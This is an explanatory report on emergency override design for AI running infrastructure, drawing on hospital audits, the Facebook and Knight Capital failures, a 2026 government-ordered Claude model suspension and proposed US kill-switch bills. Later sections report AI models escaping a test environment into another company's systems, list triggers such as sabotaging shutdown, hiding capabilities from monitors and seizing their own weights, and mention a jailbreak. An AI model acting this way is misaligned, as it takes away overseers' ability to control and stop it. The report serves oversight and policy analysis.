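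Many staff who use break-glass access to open patient records are probably just doing their jobs, which makes review hard. Suppose staff use it 1,000 times a day and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each use. Checking every use would take 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time jobs. If the hospital checks 2% instead, someone who looks up a neighbour's record once has a 98% chance of escaping review. If staff used it only ten times a month, one person could check every use in under an hour.

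Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found similar problems at four hospital trusts in 2014. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler* reports that none of the trusts checked its logs systematically for snooping, and that the few checks they made were mostly at patients' request. When asked for a reason for access, staff either had to choose from predefined reasons that didn't fit their work or could type any word or character to continue. At one trust, when one person used exceptional access, the patient's record also opened to other staff for 24 hours, so the time limit did little to protect the patient.

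*Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for the Norwegian health sector, requires staff to document why they granted themselves access, and the hospital to follow up each case as a departure from normal procedure. This rule is good for rare events, but a hospital with 1,000 cases a day couldn't follow it. The 2009 thesis concludes that access rules should fit the way care actually works, which would make exceptions rarer. Likewise, if a water company's operators break the glass every week to correct the AI's target level, they should be able to correct it with their normal permissions.

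### Emergency accounts for systems that run AI

Hospital staff mostly use emergency access to read files, but in a waterworks or power station it can move equipment, so the operator needs to control it more tightly. Microsoft publishes guidance on emergency accounts for Entra ID, its service for checking who may sign in to an organisation's systems. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. Most of the advice also applies to operational technology (the hardware and software that control physical equipment), although neither source covers it.

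Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, which should not share the weaknesses of the normal ones. If administrators usually approve sign-ins with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use a physical security key, so that a mobile network failure can't lock everyone out. The accounts should also be exempt from any sign-in policy that could block them, such as a rule that admits only approved devices.

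An organisation can lock itself out even without an outage. For security, it may give administrators their powers only on request and require approval from someone whose administrator powers are already active. If nobody has active powers, nobody can approve a request. Microsoft therefore recommends that the emergency accounts hold administrator rights permanently.

#### Keys in a safe

Microsoft recommends keeping the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places, where several authorised people can reach them. A safe protects a credential from attackers on the network, but fetching the credential takes time. The planned override of the water tank took 18 minutes and left two minutes to spare, so a five-minute walk to the safe would make the tank overflow.

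Two-person release requires two people to act together, for example because each knows half of the combination. Microsoft's guidance doesn't ask for this. Two-person release makes abuse much harder, but it can also delay a genuine response. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 90% chance of being reachable within ten minutes. If the procedure requires one particular pair, both will be reachable 81% of the time. If it accepts any two of three keyholders, the figure rises to 97%. A storm that brings down the phone network would affect all three, so a plant that uses two-person release should have two keyholders on every shift.

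#### What should expire

Microsoft specifies that emergency credentials must not expire, because staff might discover that they had expired only in a crisis. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* still recommends replacing the credentials every 90 days, and immediately after a change of personnel.

Automatic expiry is more useful for the session that a credential opens. An engineer might get four hours of access, with a second approval needed to extend it. In a plant, the end of the session must not return control to the AI, because the AI could start moving a valve while a technician was still working on it. Expiry should remove the engineer's extra permissions and leave the AI switched off until someone has checked the exit criterion.

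#### Alerts and review

Microsoft says each sign-in to an emergency account should alert other administrators. Reviewers then establish whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and compare what the person did with what the emergency required. This works because the accounts are almost never used. The Norwegian hospitals could have sent the same alerts, but nobody would have read hundreds of them a day.

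Microsoft also calls for testing the accounts at least every 90 days by having authorised staff sign in and perform administrative tasks. The staff should warn the security team first and check that the alert arrives. Without such tests, an organisation may find out during a crisis that an account no longer works.

#### Written instructions

Staff also need to know what to do once they have access. AWS recommends a runbook, a set of step-by-step instructions, for each critical process that depends on AI agents. It should cover what triggers the manual procedure, who to call, how long each step should take and when to return to automation. AWS doesn't give an example of a criterion for returning to automation, and published accounts of AI controllers in industry leave this out more often than any other part.

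AWS gives two example triggers: an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes, or a complete outage of the agents' infrastructure for five minutes. These suit office work better than a fast physical process. For the tank that overflows in 20 minutes, a 15-minute wait would use up three-quarters of the process safety time. An error rate would also miss valid but harmful commands, so the tank still needs a trigger based on the water level.

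According to AWS, the most common and most dangerous mistake is storing the runbook on the infrastructure it is meant to work around. On-call staff therefore need offline copies. AWS lists the required credentials among a runbook's contents, but in a plant the copies should give only the location of the keys, because otherwise anyone who picked up a copy could use them.

AWS also warns against manual procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out. It recommends that staff talk through the procedures every quarter and carry them out twice a year in a test environment.

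### Stopping the AI, changing it and running the process

Microsoft's emergency accounts have the Global Administrator role, which carries high privileges across the system. An operator who wants to cut off a faulty AI needs far fewer privileges. The table shows one possible way to divide them for the water tank.

| Permission | What it allows | Who has it | How they get access |
|---|---|---|---|
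| Stop the AI | Block its commands so that the fallback controller takes over | Every shift operator | Always available; the system logs each use and alerts the duty manager |
| Run the process | Set the target level or move the valve | Trained operators and technicians | Always available on site; break-glass for remote use |
| Change the AI | Alter its limits, install another version or give it back control | Named engineers | Break-glass with two people; access ends after four hours |

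Stopping the AI shouldn't require break-glass access. The operators at Yokkaichi phoned before using their stop button, and they would have hesitated even longer if they had needed to open a safe and involve a second keyholder. If the fallback controller works, the worst result of an unnecessary stop on the tank is a higher electricity bill.

An operator who is allowed to stop the AI but not to move the valve can do little if the fallback controller is also suspect. A technician who can work the valve, however, does not need permission to edit the AI's limits. Emergency authority can also lie outside the company, as when firefighters move a robotaxi or a government orders a shutdown, and those outsiders may not know how to run the process afterwards.

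Software often combines these permissions by accident. If the only way to stop an AI agent is to revoke its login, and only an administrator can do that, the operator needs administrator powers to stop it. Engineers can avoid this by creating an account whose only power is to withdraw the AI's permission to write to the controller.

### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services went offline worldwide for about six hours, as Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, later recounted. The cause was a fault in conventional software, and the repair took so long partly because the engineers' emergency access had failed too. Facebook (2021) published the sequence the next day:

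1. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. It unintentionally disconnected the whole backbone.
2. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug prevented this.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into numerical addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. They were designed to stop advertising their own location to the internet in that case, and they all did so.
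4. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers, even though the DNS servers were still running.
5. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network or through the out-of-band network, a separate connection for managing equipment. Without DNS, many of their diagnostic tools had also stopped working.
6. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to find the fault and restart the systems on site.

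When Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a Facebook spokesman had nothing to add, so the exact command and bug remain unknown.

The third step was a safety function that worked as designed. A site that loses its connection should normally withdraw so that users reach a healthy one, but in this case every site withdrew and no healthy one was left. An operator with many AI-controlled sites could face the same problem if each site shuts down when it loses contact with the centre. Each site needs a local fallback that keeps the service running, because it can't tell whether the others have lost contact as well.

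#### Independence from the failed system

An override must not depend on anything the failure could take away, including the network that carries the command, the login system, the phones, the instructions and the door locks. Facebook's out-of-band network should have met this requirement, but it was down too. The company doesn't explain why, so other operators can't tell which shared dependency to look for.

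Microsoft's emergency accounts exist only in the cloud, so they don't depend on a company's own login servers, but a plant that has lost its internet connection can't use them. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to keep separate emergency access for systems on their own premises. For the tank, the simplest version is a key switch next to the controller that physically blocks the AI's commands. It works without a network or a password, but someone has to be on site to turn it.

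A network diagram can omit a dependency, so the best test is to switch systems off. Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone. A water company could disconnect its cloud link and login server during planned maintenance and ask the night shift to stop the AI and move the valve. The drill might reveal that the runbook is on a shared drive that needs the login server, which the company could then fix before an emergency.

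#### The staged restart

Once the backbone was working again, Facebook couldn't safely restore every service at once, because a surge of traffic might have caused new crashes. Power use had also fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return to normal could have endangered anything from electrical systems to caches (fast temporary data stores). The engineers used their experience from the drills to increase the load gradually, and had no further systemwide failures.

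An infrastructure operator should return control to its AI layers in the same way. If ten tanks on a shared main went back to AI control together, all ten might start filling at once and lower the pressure. If the operator reconnects one tank and watches it for an hour before reconnecting the next, the last tank goes back nine hours after the first, but an early mistake affects only one tank.

### Knight Capital

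Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its conventional trading software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

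The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. If activated after that, Power Peg would keep sending orders without end.

In July 2012, Knight prepared new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, the seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg.

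Only 212 customer orders triggered the fault, but they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for each minute the router kept running. The loss pushed the company to the edge of bankruptcy, according to *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

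#### The repair that made it worse

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Removing the new code made the problem worse, because that code had kept the flag from activating Power Peg. The removal was a natural response to a new fault, since undoing the latest change often works. If customers' orders were evenly spread across the servers, it would have raised the share of flagged orders that went wrong from 12.5% to 100%. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the removal or the extra loss it caused.

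Knight's staff changed the system when they needed to stop it. Disconnecting the router from the market would have ended the faulty orders even if the staff had not identified the cause. It would also have left customers' orders unfilled, and Knight would still have had to sell or buy back the shares it had already traded. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and that its staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it.

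#### Why nobody stopped it sooner

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. An alert for an AI system has to go to a particular person whose job is to act on it.

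After the market opened, senior staff could see large positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The limit wasn't connected to the router. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so even an automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

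Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would also have caught the fault. This kind of check is useful for an AI controller because it doesn't require understanding how the controller works. If a pump normally gets four commands an hour and the AI sends 400, the check can reject them and switch to the fallback.

#### A rehearsed action that reduces harm

Staff should have practised any emergency action and know that it will reduce harm. Returning an AI layer to its previous version isn't certain to do so. Technicians may have recalibrated a sensor or changed the units of a measurement since that version last ran, so the old model could send worse commands than the faulty new one. It is safer to hand control to the fallback first, then test the older version on a copy of the system.

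Rehearsals should also include a check that the override worked. When an operator cuts off the tank's AI and closes the inlet, the water should stop rising within the three minutes the valve takes to close. If it is still rising after that, the next step in the runbook should be to close the independent shut-off valve. Knight's staff had no supervisory procedures to guide them through a serious incident, and the faulty orders kept going out while they searched for the source.

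Disconnection isn't always the right action to rehearse. It would have limited the damage at Knight, but the Facebook outage happened because systems were disconnected. For each process, an operator has to decide beforehand which action reduces harm when nobody yet knows the cause.

The SEC also criticised Knight's response to earlier incidents. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. Reviewers of break-glass use should check whether other systems could fail in the same way, as well as whether the person had good reason to use the access. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of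 their market access.

### How many people should have the keys

Facebook's data centres were hard to enter, and its routers were hard to modify even with physical access, which slowed the repair. The company still considered the trade-off worthwhile because it needs security every day and such outages should be rare. That is reasonable for a social network, but a town with four hours of stored water can't accept a six-hour recovery. Hospitals instead prioritise quick access to patient records because a delay could kill a patient, and the Norwegian audit documents the resulting loss of privacy.

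Suppose each keyholder has a 1% chance per year of misusing a key or losing it to a thief. If 20 people each have a key that works alone, the chance that at least one key is misused or stolen in a year is roughly 18%. With three people, it is roughly 3%. If any two of those three must act together, the chance that two keys are misused or stolen in the same year is about 0.03%. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they wouldn't be if one attacker broke into the company's network and copied every key stored there. Physical keys kept offline are much harder to steal together.

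An 18% chance a year is far too high for permission to change the AI, because an attacker could raise the AI's limits and leave it running. The same risk may be acceptable for permission to stop the AI on one tank, where misuse wastes some electricity and triggers an alert. So a large group can have permission to stop the AI on a tank, with permission to change it kept to a small group.

If one key works at many sites, an attacker who obtains it could stop the AI at every pumping station in a region. This would force all the fallbacks into use at once, and a company with two standby technicians couldn't attend to them all. Each site should therefore have its own key, and stopping the AI at several sites together should require a second person.

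## Switching off a model at its provider: the Claude suspension and proposed shutdown powers

When an operator uses an AI model from a cloud provider, both the operator and the provider can stop it. The provider can switch the model off remotely for every customer at once, and a government can order it to do so. This happened in June 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, disabled two of them for all customers after an order from the US government. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would require AI companies to have a shutdown capability ready, and one bill would let the government order them to use it.

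### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was open to the general public and had safeguards against certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5 and limited its distribution.

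The order reached Anthropic three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, describes an export control directive that cited national security authorities. The directive required the company to suspend access for "any foreign national", inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department issued it. National Law Review notes that this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

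CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone anyway and left its other models running.

#### Why the order stopped everyone

Anthropic said it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. A provider can usually tell which account a request comes from, but the account may belong to a company whose staff have many nationalities, and the request may come from the customer's software with no person named in it. National Law Review warns that giving a foreign employee indirect access to the model through a company's internal tools can count as an export, even within the United States. The order could therefore have affected an American water company with one foreign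 engineer on shift.

Anthropic cut off customers whom the order didn't name rather than risk breaching it. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX were similarly broad, disabling the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. A provider could build narrower controls in advance, for example by having each utility register the people and systems that may use its credentials. Customers would have to hand over personal data, and the work would take far longer than a Friday evening.

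Operators abroad, such as a European grid company, would have lost both models under the order even if Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality and applied narrower controls.

#### The reason for the order

The directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) said that officials had reportedly found ways to do this. Anthropic later attributed the finding to Amazon researchers.

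Anthropic's statement makes the jailbreak sound less serious than Roll Call's report does. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Roll Call describes a method that let the model identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic has an interest in minimizing the finding, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

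Anthropic complied but objected to the process. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments if a law sets out a transparent and fair procedure based on technical facts. It believes nearly all new releases would stop if the government recalled any company's model over one narrow jailbreak.

#### How access returned

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the order. The department never explained the controls, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. Without a stated reason, customers couldn't tell on 12 June what would end the controls or how long an outage to plan for.

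#### Effects on customers

There are no documented effects on critical infrastructure. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption, and National Law Review warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their systems might see interruptions, but neither described a service that failed.

The suspension probably did less damage because the two models had been on sale for only three days. Few operators could have come to depend on them, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. If the government had suspended a model that utilities had relied on for two years, it could have done much more damage.

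### Preparing to lose a model

An operator first has to know where it uses the model. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, who recommends an inventory of the AI models in critical processes, their providers, and the data and systems connected to them. National Law Review suggests looking beyond the obvious product names for aliases, routing rules and automatic fallbacks that may lead to a suspended model.

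Suppose the water tank's AI layer gets its demand forecast from a hosted model every hour. If the model becomes unavailable and the request returns an error, the tank switches to fallback automation under the "AI output stops" criterion, and the town still has water.

The situation is more dangerous if the request doesn't fail, because the provider or the water company's own software might redirect it to an older model that returns a normal-looking forecast. Nobody has tested that model on this tank, and no entry criterion has been met. The operator can catch this by specifying the exact model version and treating a reply from any other version as missing output.

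Fallback automation may be enough for one tank. An operator that needs the AI's function for longer can prepare a second provider, a model running on its own computers, or a procedure without AI.

#### A second provider

Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio tells ITPro that organisations should avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider and look for alternative models. Switching is quick if the operator has already signed a contract for a second model, connected it to its software and tested it on past data. Without that preparation, the operator would introduce an untested AI system during an emergency.

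Two providers are less independent than they look. Suppose each is unavailable for 1% of the year. If their outages have unrelated causes, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a failure at a cloud company that hosts both, that overlap increases to about nine and a half hours.

A government order can also be a shared cause of failure. An order that targets a capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, could apply to every American model that has it. A foreign operator that wants protection from US export controls therefore needs an alternative that those controls don't reach.

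#### A local model

A model that runs on the operator's own computers keeps working if the provider closes the account or the internet link fails. It will often be less capable than a hosted model, but forecasting a town's water use may not need a frontier model. The operator takes over the provider's work of maintaining and securing the model and monitoring it for misuse. Since no provider can switch the model off remotely, the operator must have a way to shut it down.

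#### A procedure without AI

Conventional rules or manual control will still work if every AI provider is unavailable, but sustaining them through a long outage is difficult. The drill proposed for chemical plants runs for 72 hours, and the June suspension lasted six times as long.

If manual control needs one extra technician on each of three daily shifts, 18 days require 54 extra shifts. Two standby technicians who each work five shifts a week can cover about 26, so the company would be unable to staff about half the shifts, even though it had passed a three-day drill. It could train more staff, borrow some from a neighbour or automate part of the procedure.

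An operator should test all its fallbacks, and at least one test should begin without warning after office hours on a Friday, the time of the week when the June order arrived. Few organisations seem ready to do this. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The question was about stopping an agent, which is easier than running a service without one.

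Once the provider restores the model, the tank should still go through recovery mode, because the provider may have changed the safeguards in the meantime and the model will have missed 18 days of changes at the plant.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and accessed the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face made the breach public. The sponsors were therefore probably already working on the bill when the breach became public.

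#### Who and what it covers

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions every year.

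A water company that uses a model only to run its own tanks wouldn't be covered, because it doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The provider would have to maintain the shutdown capability, leaving the water company to cope with any shutdown.

The revenue test is unclear for new models. If "such technology" means a single model, a model released in June has no revenue from the previous year, and its maker might not be covered until at least the following January. If it means all of a company's large models together, there is no such gap. DHS could settle this when it updates the definitions.

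#### What companies must be able to do

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) also lists throttling, or slowing the model down, as a required ability. In the bill's text, throttling is only part of a graduated framework that DHS "shall consider" when it writes the rules.

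The framework, the part most relevant to infrastructure, includes disabling a single capability and moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. DHS must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it only has to consider this risk and could write rules that require no backup.

A backup would also need the operator's cooperation, because a provider can offer an earlier model but can't switch a waterworks to manual control. An earlier version isn't necessarily safe, as Knight Capital's failed repair showed.

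#### What triggers an order

DHS could issue an order once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
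- Loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The loss-of-control trigger requires no harm. If a model opened a valve after an operator had told it not to, and the operator closed it within a minute, that could count as a covered incident. DHS could then order a shutdown affecting every customer. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should rule this out, but DHS decides what is proportionate.

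In other ways, the triggers are narrow. The June order followed a jailbreak, a weakness that a user exploits, which doesn't appear to fit any of the four triggers. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind that episode, in which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law. The government might still have to use export law under the bill, because DHS can redefine which companies and systems the bill covers but can't add to the list of incidents.

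The definitions also exclude anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's July incident began in an internal evaluation, so a company in the same position could argue that DHS had no power to issue an order. DHS could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's systems.

#### After an order

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the model's weights and records, notify operators and users, confirm that the order has been carried out | Company | As soon as practicable |
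| Ask DHS to reconsider | Company | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Decide on the request | DHS | Five days; no decision counts as a refusal |
| Ask a federal appeals court to review the order | Company | 60 days after the order |
| Restore the model | Not given | Not given |

The bill has no rule on restoring a model, so an order could remain in force long after the danger had passed. Even the Right-to-Override proposal sets a time limit for every pause. Preserving the weights at least makes it possible to restart the model.

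Under the bill, only the company that receives the order can ask for reconsideration. A hospital or grid operator that depends on the model cannot, although it may know far more than the provider about what a shutdown would do. The procedure can also take up to seven days, while the town in the earlier example has four hours of stored water.

Notice to users must include the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable", but the bill doesn't require advance notice. A few hours' warning would let an operator bring in extra staff before the model stops. Giving that warning would be reasonable if the danger came from occasional misuse, but not if the model were actively attacking something.

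#### Penalties

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violating the shutdown requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A minor violation or technical defect wouldn't count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

The larger fine would be severe for a company just above the revenue threshold. At $500 million a year, it earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the fine would be almost 15 times that amount. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so if the order required a complete shutdown, the fine for ignoring it would be much less than the revenue lost by obeying. DHS could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which might be a stronger deterrent.

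### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the companies would decide when to use the switch. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected.

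Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and proposed a bipartisan committee to study it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy rejected the committee as another delay. He called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

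Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel will study a kill switch for advanced AI as one option, The Indian Express (2026) reported. About two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who decides on a shutdown | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
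| AI Kill Switch Act | Require a shutdown capability and create emergency orders | The company, or DHS by order | In the House; stalled, according to The Indian Express |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch in advanced models | The company | Fast-track request blocked on 16 September |
| California's executive order | Have experts study a kill switch | Not yet decided | In force since 18 September; no duty on companies to install one |

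Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a separate AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced nine days earlier, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. None of these bills had become law by late September, and ITPro expected that it could take months for the president to sign one.

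### The debate over kill switches

Supporters argue that companies need the ability to shut down a model before an emergency happens. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A company that has to work out how to do so during an incident may lose time, as Knight Capital did when it took 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading system. A legal requirement would also make companies maintain this ability when they are under pressure to spend the money elsewhere.

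The June suspension shows that Anthropic could already switch off a hosted model on the day it was told to, so the requirement might add little for a model that runs on the provider's servers and doesn't resist. It matters more for companies with weaker controls and for AI systems that interfere with a shutdown. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says in the sponsors' announcement that models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere.

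Supporters also expect a commercial benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares kill switches to the brakes that let cars go fast, and Guccione argues that customers could rely on controls they can verify instead of a company's promises. An operator deciding whether to let a model run a pumping station would find a tested shutdown procedure and a tested way to keep pumping afterwards equally useful, but the bill doesn't require the second.

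#### Should the company or the government decide?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, sees a problem with leaving the decision to companies, as Kennedy's version does. Shutting down a data centre stops the work of all its customers, which exposes the company to complaints and legal claims. If the company isn't liable for the harm caused by leaving the model on, it has little reason to use the switch.

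Vermeer also notes that whoever uses a kill switch has to act quickly and be fairly sure that it is necessary, which is harder for a government official than for the people who run the model. The House bill partly addresses this by letting either the company or the government act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, without giving DHS direct access to its servers. But DHS must first establish that an incident has occurred and consult two other parts of the government, so it would be a slow backup if a model failed quickly. Legal protection for companies that shut a model down in good faith would give the people with the best information more reason to act.

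#### Services that fail with the model

Barlet warns that a kill switch could itself cause disruption and economic harm if a company or government used it too readily or without clear standards. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* sums up the question as who gets to shut a model down, but for an essential service, what runs after the shutdown is at least as important.

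A shutdown at the provider forces every customer to rely on its fallback at the same time. Suppose 50 utilities use the same model and each fallback has a 95% chance of working. The chance that all 50 work is only about 8%, and on average two or three fail. If each fallback has a 99% chance, all of them work about 60% of the time. Utilities can lend technicians to a neighbour that has a breakdown, but when the shutdown affects all of them, they need their technicians themselves.

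Providers could limit the harm by keeping a list of accounts that run essential services, like the protected circuits on a power grid, and cutting those off last. The House bill already requires companies to be able to suspend access by account. This exemption would have made sense in June, when the concern was that some users might misuse the model, because a known water company was unlikely to be among them. The exemption would be dangerous if the model itself had become untrustworthy, because the model would stay in control where it could do the most harm. In that case, the operators of essential services would have to move to their fallbacks first.

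#### Copies that the provider can't reach

A provider can stop only the copies it controls. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI exists on phones, laptops and networks, and someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. A shutdown order to the developer wouldn't stop a model that an attacker had stolen or a company had downloaded to its own machines.

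The software that calls a model can also switch to another one. A water company might use this to keep its forecasts running, but the same feature could let a malfunctioning agent continue through a second provider after the first cuts it off. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the provider's switch to stop an agent in its own plant. Blocking the agent's permission to write to the controller works whichever model the agent uses.

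These limits make a provider's kill switch a partial remedy. It could still be worth having, because the largest hosted models serve the most customers and may be able to do the most damage.

#### A target for attackers

The Indian Express reports concerns that hackers could take over a kill switch. An attacker who controlled the switch could stop a model for thousands of customers without breaking into any of their systems. A two-person rule was a sensible precaution for the keys to several pumping stations, and a switch at the provider needs at least as much protection.

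The House bill doesn't give the government a switch of its own that an attacker could steal, but an attacker could still cause a shutdown by forging an order. A company that receives a shutdown order should confirm it with a known official over a separate channel. The channel and the officials have to be agreed beforehand, or the check could delay a genuine order by hours.

#### Political misuse

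A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. The June suspension gives critics a reason to worry about this, although nobody has shown that it was political. Zafar writes that the restrictions began after the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. That sequence doesn't establish a political motive, but nobody can rule one out because the Commerce Department never published its reasons.

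Supporters can reply that the government already has such a power under export law, and that the House bill would add a list of triggers, a report to Congress and review by a court. Those additions would be a real improvement on the June procedure. The weak point is the first appeal. It goes to the department that issued the order, which can reject it by doing nothing for five days. The bill also exempts from disclosure the non-public information that companies submit. This protects trade secrets, but it could leave a utility unable to find out why it lost its model.

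## What infrastructure operators are required or advised to do

Operators that use AI to run pumps or substations can find requirements and advice mainly in the EU AI Act, Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 and guidance that nine government agencies published in December 2025. Of these, only Montana's act already imposes duties on operators of infrastructure AI, and it requires very little. The shutdown bills in Congress would regulate the companies that develop AI models, and California's emergency rules cover only driverless vehicles.

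### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* gives the six for critical infrastructure: digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The AI has to be a safety component in running one of these.

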